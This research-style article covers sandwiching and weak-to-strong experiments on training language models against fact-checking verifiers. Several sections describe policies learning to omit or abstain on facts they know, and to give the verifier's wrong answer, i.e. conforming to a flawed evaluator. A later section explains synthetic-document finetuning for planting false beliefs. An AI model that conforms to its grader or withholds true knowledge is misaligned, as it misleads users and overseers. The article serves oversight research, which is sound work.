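# Sandwiching experiments on honesty when a language model knows more than its fact-checking reward model

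## The verifier, the policy and the answer key

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such models answer questions fluently, but some of what they write is false, and researchers call these false statements hallucinations. A common way to reduce them is to train the model further using an automatic fact-checker. The model writes an answer, the fact-checker scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and the fact-checker is called the *verifier*.

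A verifier can check an answer only against the documents available to it. The policy has learned from a much larger body of text, so it will sometimes have a fact that the verifier lacks. After training, the policy might still report what it has learned, or it might write whatever passes the check. People who supervise AI systems more capable than they are face much the same uncertainty, and AI safety researchers study it with an experimental design called *sandwiching*. They place a model between a supervisor who knows less than the model and an expert who knows more. Only the supervisor guides the model, and the expert grades the result at the end. Training against a fact-checker fits this design when an experimenter controls which facts each side has. The *answer key* is the experimenter's list of those facts, which is hidden from the verifier.

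### How a verifier makes a reward

Claim-by-claim checking began as a measuring tool. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) graded biographies written by language models. It split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not. Annotators marked each atomic fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, and a biography's score was the share marked "supported", with irrelevant ones counted in the total. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. An automated version of the grading, which replaced the annotators with a search step and a language model, estimated such scores with an error below 2% and was cheap enough to run on 6,500 biographies.

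Later researchers turned the measurement into a reward. Suppose a user asks about an imaginary Tarn Bridge, and the policy answers that the Tarn Bridge, a steel arch by Ada Holm, opened in 1931. Checking the answer takes four steps:

1. The verifier splits the answer into claims that can stand alone: the Tarn Bridge is a steel arch; Ada Holm designed it; it opened in 1931.
2. For each claim it searches the web, or a fixed store of documents, and retrieves the passages that look most relevant.
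3. A language model reads each claim beside its passages and gives a verdict. Here an encyclopedia page confirms the steel arch and the designer but has 1935 as the opening year, so the claim about 1931 fails.
4. A formula adds up the verdicts. In the simplest version the reward is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, which comes to 2/3.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a verifier along these lines at Meta. Google Search supplied the evidence, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) extracted and judged the claims. They cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds. Speed matters because the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each needs a score. The training algorithm then makes the answers that scored above the group's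 average more likely and the rest less likely. The policy gets no explanation of the verdicts. Under the simple formula, an answer that moved the bridge's opening to 1935, or left the year out, would get a perfect score and rank above the answer with 1931, whichever year was right.

The Meta team's method lowered the average measured hallucination rate on six test sets by 23.1 percentage points. But the measurements came from another verifier, the slower one on which the training verifier was based. The result shows that the policy's answers passed this kind of check more often, but not what happened to facts that no search turned up.

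*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) checks the answer as a whole and gives no reward if the verifier finds any contradiction between it and the documents. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores each claim between −1 for contradiction and +1 for support.

All of these designs judge a claim against a source. Min and colleagues deliberately asked whether Wikipedia supported a claim, not whether the claim was true in general. For most claims the two questions have the same answer, but the answers can differ when the source leaves something out. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. Nearly a quarter were marked unsupported because a page didn't mention something it ought to mention if the claim were true, such as an actress's part in a well-known film. Another 10% were annotator errors, typically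 over details missing from the subject's page. One biography correctly said that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia mentions this on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's, and the annotator marked the claim as unsupported. An automatic verifier that retrieved only Arbore's page could easily make the same error.

A verifier can also reach the wrong verdict when it has the right evidence. The usual verifiers sometimes respond to the wording of a claim or to an irrelevant passage. To detect this, Xie and colleagues removed the most relevant evidence and ran the check again. When the verdict barely changed, it was less likely to match that of human annotators. In training, such a verdict counts as much as a sound one unless the designer gives it less weight, as Xie and colleagues do.

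### Truthfulness, honesty and conformity

In a variant of the Tarn Bridge example, the bridge opened in 1930, the policy learned 1931 from a misprint, and the verifier's encyclopedia page gives 1935. *Truthfulness* is saying what is true, so the truthful answer is 1930. *Honesty* is saying what one believes, true or not, so the honest answer is 1931. *Conformity* is saying what the verifier will accept, whatever one believes, so the conforming answer is 1935.

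*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines truthfulness and honesty exactly. Suppose a question asks for the value of some variable Y, such as the opening year. An answer y is truthful if Y = y in the world. It is honest if no other value of Y is more probable than y under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent has observed. A system that lacks the facts can always be honest, but it cannot always be truthful. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, truthfulness and honesty coincide for a capable enough agent that is in a position to work out the answer, because its best guesses are then always correct. This gives some reason to hope that rewarding true answers will produce honest models.

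Their nearest equivalent to conformity is the "evaluation simulator", an agent that always answers with the evaluator's best guess. Conformity also covers vague answers and answers that omit the doubtful claim, which a verifier will often accept as readily as the answer in its own documents.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a different one, provided that its answers to related questions agree. This definition leaves open the disputed question of whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. The benchmark then applies pressure, for instance by requesting text in which a false statement would be convenient, and counts a lie when the model's statement contradicts its belief. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated strongly with training compute (a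 rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match in order), while honesty tended to fall as compute increased (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, and the pressure came from prompts, so the results are weak evidence about a policy that has trained against a verifier. The method of recording belief and statement separately still applies to such a policy.

Even that method has a weakness in this setting, because training against a verifier could also change the policy's answers to neutral questions. An experimenter can partly avoid this problem by using a *planted fact*, a usually invented fact that is taught to the policy and withheld from the verifier. The experimenter then knows what the policy had learned before the reward began to affect it.

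### Where sandwiching comes from

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to run experiments on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task in hand. The obstacle to such experiments is plain enough. If a system really did surpass everyone, nobody could grade its work, and nobody could tell whether a method of supervision had succeeded. Cotra's way round this was to choose tasks on which a model already does better than some people but worse than others. The design has three roles:

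- The **non-expert** wants the task done well but lacks some of the knowledge or skill it requires. The non-expert supervises the model.
- The **model** has most of the knowledge it needs, but does not reliably put that knowledge to use for the person in charge.
- The **expert** can judge the work properly, and does so only at the end.

Cotra illustrated sandwiching with medical advice. A language model has read far more medical research than any one doctor, but also a great deal of outdated research and uninformed chatter. The experiment tests whether people with no medical training can get the model to give only sound advice. They may question it, compare its answers and train it further, but they may not consult a doctor or open a medical textbook, because the aim is to find methods that still work when no expert exists.

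Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They simplified the design by letting participants chat with a 52-billion-parameter model but not retrain it, and by using the known answers to multiple-choice questions in place of the expert. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five, so they had to rely on the model to find what they needed.

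Each task had five participants and samples of 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant per task from the results because these two, without any help, scored far higher than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and beat the model's best score. Sandwiching requires supervisors who are weaker than the model at the task. The other participants' accuracy was as follows.

| Who answered | MMLU (%) | QuALITY (%) |
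|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best automatic method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participant with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, and beat the model's best automatic score by about ten percentage points on both tasks. So the model contained knowledge that direct questions failed to bring out, and people who lacked that knowledge could still get some of it. Participants reported asking for single facts before asking for an answer, and restarting the conversation to check whether the model's answers were consistent.

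The result still fell short of the experts, and confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. At the highest confidence the scale allowed, the combined vote was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they had no way to check them. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor of a more knowledgeable system would not. Bowman and colleagues consider this one of the main departures from the full design, although they found little sign that participants improved over time.

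Researchers still use the protocol, and programs now fill some of the human roles. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a method for helping people without software expertise specify a website. A language model played the non-expert in most of their trials. They wrote down the requirements of real websites in advance, and another language model counted how many the finished specification met. The list of requirements took the place of an expert, and an answer key can do the same for factual questions.

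### A weak model as supervisor

Nobody trained the model in the test by Bowman and colleagues. A policy that learns from a verifier's reward is closer to the setup of Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who worked at OpenAI and replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. The experiment needs three scores on the same task:

1. Train a small model on true labels (correct answers) and measure its accuracy. This model is the weak supervisor. Then have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
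2. Train a large model on the weak supervisor's labels and measure its accuracy against the true ones.
3. Train the same large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model could do on the task if the supervision were perfect.

When the large model beats the supervisor whose labels it learned from, Burns and colleagues speak of *weak-to-strong generalization*. Their measure of it is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

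PGR = (weakly supervised strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the large model scores 75% after training on weak labels, and the ceiling is 80%, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 1 means that weak supervision did as well as true labels would have, 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means that it did worse. Burns and colleagues found positive values in most of their settings, but rarely values near 1.

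PGR measures accuracy, so it bears directly on truthfulness and only indirectly on honesty. It requires true labels for two of its three terms and for all of the grading. In an experiment, someone has the answer key, but nobody could compute a PGR for a system whose knowledge went beyond that of every available expert.

### Which facts matter

With the weak supervisor now a program, the step to fact-checking is short.

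| Role in sandwiching | Chat experiment with people | Weak-to-strong training | Training against a fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | Participants short of knowledge or time | Small model | Verifier with limited documents |
| Model | 52-billion-parameter assistant | Large model | Policy |
| Expert | Known answers to the questions | True labels | Answer key |

The match is imperfect because a verifier can look things up, which the participants could not do, and on many topics it will have better information than the policy. It is a *weak* supervisor only for particular facts, so an average score over all facts would obscure the result. It helps to sort the facts by whether the verifier and the policy have them. The verifier "has" a fact if its documents contain the fact and it finds and reads the passage correctly.

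| | Verifier has the fact | Verifier lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy knows the fact** | The honest answer is true, and it passes the check | **The group that matters:** the honest answer is true, and it may fail the check |
| **Policy does not know the fact** | The verifier can catch a wrong guess | Only the answer key can tell a right guess from a wrong one |

When the verifier and the policy both have a fact, an honest policy and a conforming policy write the same thing, so experiments on those facts alone can't distinguish them. When only the verifier has the fact, the reward corrects the policy or makes it more cautious, as its designers intended. Facts that neither has are useful mainly as a control, because they show how often the policy guesses correctly.

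The remaining facts are those the policy knows and the verifier lacks. Some are *silent facts*, which the verifier's documents neither support nor contradict. Arbore's job at the newspaper is a silent fact for a reader who has only Arbore's page. Others are *conflicting facts*, which the documents contradict. The bridge's opening year would be a conflicting fact if the policy had the true year, 1930, and the encyclopedia page said 1935. The difference matters because some reward formulas penalize claims that lack support, while others penalize only claims that are contradicted.

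Burns and colleagues describe two expectations for weak supervision in general, and both apply to this group. The first is that training draws out what the policy already knows. On most facts the policy earns its reward by reporting its knowledge accurately, and if it learns to do that in general, it will keep giving 1930 for the Tarn Bridge and will state silent facts when they are relevant. The second is that the policy learns to predict its supervisor, errors included, because training rewards agreement with the supervisor. Friedl and colleagues prove a strong version of this for an idealized agent. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, an agent that maximizes its reward under all conditions becomes an evaluation simulator. Such a policy would answer 1935 or leave the year out, and it would omit silent facts wherever an unsupported claim would lower its reward.

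## What the reward teaches about facts the verifier lacks

Both expectations are about what a policy learns from thousands of answers. The reward for a single answer is easier to determine, because it depends only on the formula and the verifier's documents.

### One planted fact, four possible answers

Suppose an experimenter teaches the policy two facts about the Tarn Bridge and keeps both from the verifier. One is that the bridge's first toll-keeper was Mara Quist, which the encyclopedia page doesn't mention (the silent fact). The other is that the bridge opened in 1930, while the page gives 1935 (the conflicting fact). The policy is 95% sure of each.

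Asked about the bridge, the policy writes three claims that the documents support and then has room for a fourth. It can state a planted fact, leave it out, invent something else (another name or another year) or, for the opening year, repeat the encyclopedia's version. Two rules could score the result:

- The **strict rule** penalizes every unsupported claim. The reward is the share of supported claims, as in the simple formula above.
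- The **lenient rule** penalizes only contradicted claims. The reward is 1 if the documents contradict nothing in the answer, and 0 otherwise.

| What the policy does | Silent fact, strict | Silent fact, lenient | Conflicting fact, strict | Conflicting fact, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the planted fact | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Leaves it out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents something else | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
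| Repeats the verifier's version | none exists | none exists | 1 | 1 |

For the silent fact, the strict rule makes leaving it out the best choice, because naming Mara Quist is penalized as heavily as naming someone who never existed. The lenient rule removes that penalty, but it gives the same reward for the true name, an invented name and saying nothing. For the conflicting fact, both rules reward the honest answer less than saying nothing or answering 1935, and no more than a year picked at random.

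The table does not include the policy's 95% confidence. A grader with the answer key could give 1 for a right claim, 0 for an omission and −1 for a wrong claim, and stating the fact would then earn 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average. The verifier's reward depends instead on the chance that the documents agree with the claim, which is about zero for both planted facts, whatever the policy's confidence.

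### Strict and lenient rewards in practice

Chen and colleagues at Meta used a strict rule with two additions. Their reward, built on a checker called VeriScore, is:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over the original model's, and 0 if not. The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance. The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1.

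The detail term gives no reward for facts the verifier lacks, because it counts only supported claims. For the bridge, three supported claims score 3/4 on the first term, and adding the unsupported claim about the toll-keeper lowers that to 3/5. In general, an extra claim raises the first term on average only if its chance of being supported is greater than the term's current value, F / (T + 1). This threshold is higher when the rest of the answer is better supported.

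In a long answer, the strict rule penalizes a silent fact only slightly, and a well-designed second term can sometimes offset the penalty. After training, the Meta model's answers averaged 29.0 supported and 10.8 unsupported claims. One more unsupported claim would lower the first term of such an answer from about 0.71 to 0.69. If the extra fact led the judge to prefer the answer, the relevance bonus of 0.1 would more than make up for that loss.

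Before training, the averages were 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims, so training increased supported detail and halved the number of unsupported claims. The count doesn't show how many of the eleven lost claims were true, because it combines errors with true claims the verifier couldn't support. The relevance term was necessary because without it the policy learned to pad its answers with true generalities. With the detail term but no relevance term, 74.5% of claims had support, but the evaluation judge preferred the trained model's answers only 36.9% of the time. In an early experiment, the policy answered a question about Leon Wildes by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law.

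*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by a different team (Chen and colleagues), uses the lenient rule unchanged under the name Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). Under this rule, as the table indicates, a claim isn't penalized if the documents don't address it. But the policy doesn't have access to the documents, so it can't be certain which claims those are. Each added claim brings some risk of a contradiction and can never raise the reward. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of contradicting a document, an answer with 30 claims would pass 21% of the time and one with 15 claims 46% of the time.

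A separate part of the training objective keeps facts in the answer by penalizing the policy for drifting away from the original model. When this penalty was too weak, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, the share of incorrect claims in long answers from an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). These counts don't establish that training removed almost only false claims, because the evaluation counted a claim as correct only if retrieved evidence supported it. If the policy dropped a true fact that was missing from the evidence, that fact would be counted among the roughly 16 incorrect claims removed.

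The VeriScore and Binary RAR rewards give similar results. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with each reward and scored them on a measure that combines the share of supported claims with their number. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with VeriScore and 68.1 with Binary RAR. Qwen3-8B barely changed, going from 65.6 to 65.2 with VeriScore and 65.8 with Binary RAR. The rewards differ in how they treat facts the verifier lacks, but these scores are little evidence about that difference because the measure gives no credit for true claims without support.

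A third option is to leave out facts the verifier lacks when building the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sampled eight answers per question from the original model and checked each claim against a copy of Wikipedia, labelling it "support", "refute" or "not enough info". Supported claims went onto a checklist, and the policy earned reward for including them. The supported and refuted claims were also used to train a small model that scores the truth of any claim without looking it up. Claims labelled "not enough info" were left out of both the checklist and the training data. The small model therefore scores facts missing from Wikipedia by generalizing from claims that Wikipedia did settle. Li and colleagues report a better balance of precision and coverage than with rewards based on FActScore, which increased precision but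 reduced coverage.

### Rewards for abstaining and for avoiding errors

On short questions the policy can also say "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, give such an answer a reward of its own:

r = +1 if the answer is correct, 0 if the policy abstains, −1 if the answer is wrong

If p is the chance that the grader marks an answer correct, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which beats the zero earned by abstaining when p is above one half. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, an 8-billion-parameter model with access to retrieved documents went from 43.5% wrong answers to 19.4%, and from 48.8% right answers to 56.6%. Zero worked well as the reward for abstaining. A reward of 0.5 reduced wrong answers to 15.8% but raised abstentions from 24.0% to 33.7%, and a reward of −0.5 raised wrong answers to 26.9%.

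Wei and colleagues graded against reference answers, so their grader had the facts. If a grader had only the encyclopedia page on the Tarn Bridge, the same formula would give −1 for 1930, 0 for "I don't know" and +1 for 1935. A policy that is unsure of the date could abstain without penalty, but one that is sure of 1930 would score higher by saying "I don't know" than by stating what it knows.

The lenient rule has another weakness, which is that an acceptance proves very little. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, start from this weakness. They call a verifier one-sided when its rejections are nearly always right but its acceptances include many errors. A program that fails a test has a bug, for instance, while a program that passes may still have one. Their method never directly reinforces an accepted answer and only makes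 rejected answers less likely. For a group of G answers, of which the verifier accepts c, the loss that training minimizes is:

loss = (c / G) · (1 / G) · sum over rejected answers of (2 / β) · log(1 + (π / π₀)^β)

π is the policy's current probability of writing the rejected answer, π₀ is the original model's probability, and β sets how sharply the pressure fades once π has dropped well below π₀. The factor c / G switches training off when every answer in the group failed, because the group then contains no better answer to move the policy toward. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 52.9% of programming, logic and mathematics problems within 16 attempts, compared with 46.9% before training and 48.9% after ordinary training on the same verdicts.

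Xu and colleagues did not test the method on factual claims, and it would only partly suit such claims. Combined with a lenient verifier, it would not reinforce an invented toll-keeper merely because no document contradicted the name. But the method relies on trustworthy rejections, and a conflicting fact is by definition a true statement that the verifier rejects. If 12 of 16 answers gave 1930 and 4 gave 1935, the loss would push down the probability of the 12 honest answers at a quarter of full strength. Even in mathematics, where a language model acted as the verifier, about 3% to 4% of its rejections were of correct solutions.

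### Correct answers lost in training

The formulas predict that policies will hold back some of what they know, and accuracy on questions with an answer key gives a rough check. After training with Binary RAR, Chen and colleagues found that the policy abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a science exam. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. When they required an answer to every question, accuracy was about the same as before (20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA), so the policy could still give the correct answers it had been withholding.

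A poor verifier can cause a much larger loss. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model-based grader with simple rules, the policy answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and had a truthfulness score (right answers minus wrong ones) of −3.6. It therefore gave almost no right answers, although the same model had answered 56.6% of questions correctly with the model-based grader. They attributed the difference to that grader's finer judgments, for example about partly correct answers. If a verifier often fails to recognize right answers, abstaining is the safest response.

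Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured the loss directly, on facts they knew the policy had. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for abstaining. Instead of checking documents, the verifier, another language model of similar size, estimated the probability that an answer was correct. At its default setting, the verifier accepted so many wrong answers that the policy learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the verifier accepted only 35% of the policy's answers before training.

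At that setting, an answer needed an estimated probability above 0.98. The judge gave 0.96 to Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. The policy answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Yue and Vance tested a Llama model on 187 other former-state capitals that it had known beforehand. It refused to give 98% of them but still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When they blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

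This matches the strict column of the table. The judge was reasonably well informed about former states but less than certain, so the threshold led it to reject answers about them. The policy still had the knowledge but stopped reporting it. Overall accuracy and abstention rates would not have revealed this loss, because they looked like those of a policy trained with an equally strict grader that didn't have this weakness.

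Such refusals follow from the average reward for each kind of answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that give an amount b for an answer that nobody checks, such as "I don't know", and an amount r for an attempt that a checker confirms. If the checker confirms a share p of attempts, the average reward for an attempt is pr, and training should favor attempts when pr / b is greater than 1. They tested this on logic puzzles, computer code and school mathematics, and no run that started above 1 ended with the model stuck on the unchecked answer. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also escaped, because practice raised p in time. When the documents don't mention a fact and the rule is strict, p is close to zero, and practice cannot raise it while the documents stay the same.

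A high confirmation rate also does not guarantee that a policy keeps answering. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), the penalty for errors was large enough that answering was worthwhile only above about 82% accuracy. The model should have answered the prompts tested, since it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but its typical probability of answering fell below 1% within ten training steps. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" under fixed rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the policy learns to abstain before it has found the answers it could get right. A planted-fact experiment therefore needs a control in which the verifier has the facts. Otherwise, researchers could mistake this kind of collapse for conformity.

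### Whether equal observations rule out honesty

Mara Quist and an invented toll-keeper earn the same reward under either rule. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) generalize from this kind of tie to prove that some honest behavior cannot be learned. In their example, a model is asked what a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto concluded. The study exists in world A, but neither the study nor the researcher exists in world B.

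They call a policy *epistemically honest*, with a margin of error ε, if it answers correctly with probability at least 1 − ε when a question has a verifiable answer, and abstains with at least that probability when it has none. This is closer to truthfulness than to honesty, because it depends on the state of the world.

Their first theorem concerns a policy whose output depends only on the question. Such a policy behaves identically in both worlds, so it would have to answer and abstain with probability at least 1 − ε each. This is impossible for any ε below one half, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. The result has little bearing on planted facts, because planting a fact changes the policy. A policy that learned about Mara Quist and one that did not can respond differently to the same question.

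The second theorem, on learnability, comes nearer to the fact-checking case. It allows the policy to consult documents, so that it could in principle behave differently in the two worlds, and asks whether a supervisor could train it to do so. The supervisor has a budget B for each check. If checking an answer costs more than B, the supervisor sees only the question and the answer. The theorem assumes that some plausible answer is too expensive to check in either world. The proof then runs as follows:

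1. When the policy gives this answer, the supervisor observes the same thing in both worlds: the question, the answer and no check result.
2. The reward depends only on what the supervisor observes, so it is the same in both worlds.
3. The training update depends on the observation and the reward, so the expected update is also the same.
4. Epistemic honesty requires the policy to give the answer in world A and to abstain in world B.
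5. Identical updates cannot teach the policy to separate the worlds, so no learning algorithm that relies on this supervisor can converge to epistemic honesty in both.

Steps 1 and 2 are sound, and they apply to any verifier whose documents contain nothing about the claim. Adding judges does not help if each sees only what the previous one passed on, as Mason and Anand also prove. This result does not apply to a judge with new documents.

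Step 3 of the argument fails as an account of training because an update depends on the policy's current behavior as well as on the reward. For a choice between two responses, Bottman and Oblomkov derive the average push from a group of n samples as (n − 1) · h · (1 − h) · (difference in reward), where h is the current probability of one of the responses. With groups of eight and a strict rule that favors omission by the same amount in every case, a policy that states a fact 95% of the time gets a push of 0.33 times the difference, and one that states it half the time gets 1.75 times the difference. So the same reward initially suppresses a hesitant guess about five times as fast as a confident memory. Under the lenient rule, the difference in reward for a silent fact is zero, so there is no push. Equal rewards therefore cannot teach a policy to name the toll-keepers it remembers and abstain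 on the rest, but a policy that already does this could continue.

Mason and Anand draw a narrower conclusion than the theorem's wording suggests. They apply it only to supervision at deployment, where someone must check a finished model's answers under limits of time and cost. They exclude retraining for honesty because people who label training data can take as long as they need. But an automatic verifier has to keep pace with training and can use only what its search returns, so for silent facts the theorem's assumptions can hold during training too. For conflicting facts the assumptions fail, because the verifier returns a wrong result, which the definitions don't allow for.

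The theorem also doesn't determine which behavior the policy learns when the reward cannot separate the two worlds. Mason and Anand observe that supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to an abstention, which favors fabrication. A strict fact-checker favors omission instead. The proof also treats the uncheckable question in isolation, whereas a real policy uses the same parameters for every answer and gets most of its training on claims that the verifier can check. Yue and Vance found refusals on new questions, which shows that habits can spread beyond the training set. The proof doesn't determine whether honest reporting or conformity would spread from checkable facts to uncheckable ones.

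## How such an experiment is built and scored

Answering the question that Mason and Anand's proof leaves open requires an experiment. The experimenter has to produce facts that the policy knows and the verifier doesn't, and confirm both conditions before training starts.

### Making the knowledge gap

The most controlled method is to invent a fact and teach it to the policy. Researchers usually do this by *synthetic document finetuning*, in which a language model writes many documents that treat the fact as true and the target model then trains on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this recipe:

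1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the fact is true, including its background and consequences.
2. Have a language model write documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and train the target model to predict the text.

For the Tarn Bridge, the documents might include an obituary of Mara Quist and a guidebook entry on the toll-house. The experimenter would keep all of them out of the verifier's index. Nobody had written about Quist before, so the verifier's own language model cannot have learned about her in training, and the policy can only have learned about her from the experimenter's documents.

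A policy can sometimes guess even invented details. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in documents they had generated at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. If the planted toll-keeper had that name, a copy of the policy that was not trained on the documents might still guess it. Asking that copy the same questions shows how often this happens.

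The opposite method leaves the policy unchanged and removes real facts from the verifier. The experimenter can delete pages from the verifier's index or use an old copy of it. Li and colleagues, for instance, checked claims against a copy of Wikipedia dated July 16, 2025. For a verifier with that copy, later events are silent facts, and anything that has since changed, such as the holder of an office, is a conflicting fact. A policy trained on newer text may know both kinds, and these clearly count as real knowledge because the policy learned them in the ordinary way.

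But a deleted fact may still appear on another page, like Arbore's newspaper job, or the verifier's language model may have learned it in training. The experimenter therefore has to run the finished verifier on every claim in the answer key and keep only the claims the verifier fails to support.

The policy's knowledge needs checking too, because models learn facts unevenly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. An old index may select for this kind of partial knowledge, because a policy's training data contains little writing about events from its last months.

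The experimenter can also keep the documents complete and have a smaller language model read them. This comes closest to the setup of Burns and colleagues, whose supervisor was weak because it lacked ability. But nobody has a list of the smaller model's mistakes in advance. Li and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model to label claims and trained a 14-billion-parameter one to check answers. The claims on which two such models disagree would be a starting point for such a list.

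| Way of making the gap | What stays the same | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the policy invented facts | The verifier and its documents | The policy's general ability and its sense of what is real |
| Delete pages from the index | The policy | Verdicts on other claims that relied on those pages |
| Use an old copy of the index | The policy | The facts are all recent, so the policy may be less sure of them |
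| Use a smaller verifier | The policy and the documents | Errors fall on claims that are hard to judge, whether or not the policy knows them |

Only the first method changes the policy, and it raises the question of what the policy has actually learned.

### Whether a planted fact becomes knowledge

A policy that merely recites a planted fact conceals nothing when it stops reciting it under the verifier's reward. Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models hold such facts by planting 24 false ones, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. Others altered a known recent event, contained a subtle technical error, or contradicted basic knowledge, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

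The tests asked for the fact directly and also gave models tasks that depended on it. One model, which had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To apply pressure, Slocum and colleagues told models that their recent training had included something false, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. They also used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, trained to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones.

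Facts planted through documents mostly passed the tests. The models used these facts in related tasks and defended them in debate, and the probes classified the planted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. Longer reasoning made little difference in a second model, Qwen3-32B. The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The model with the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Two methods that take less compute did worse. When challenged, models abandoned facts that appeared only in the prompt, and facts inserted by directly editing a model's parameters seldom carried over to related tasks.

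In a stricter test with 20 false and 20 true facts planted in an 8-billion-parameter model, Slocum and colleagues trained new probes to find any signal that separated falsehoods from truths across all subjects. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five that altered recent events. Mara Quist's name resembles the facts that were easiest to plant, because it contradicts nothing the policy has read. A fact that contradicts what the policy has read about a real subject is harder to plant and needs to be plausible.

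Behavioral tests alone may not distinguish role-play from belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, re-examined four earlier measures based on multiple-choice and open questions. A Llama model instructed to pretend that a false fact about honey was true scored 100% on all four, even though the instruction had not changed what it knew. A model trained on 10,000 documents about the false fact scored lower. The instructed model also kept up the pretense almost perfectly when the author added prompts meant to expose a shallow belief.

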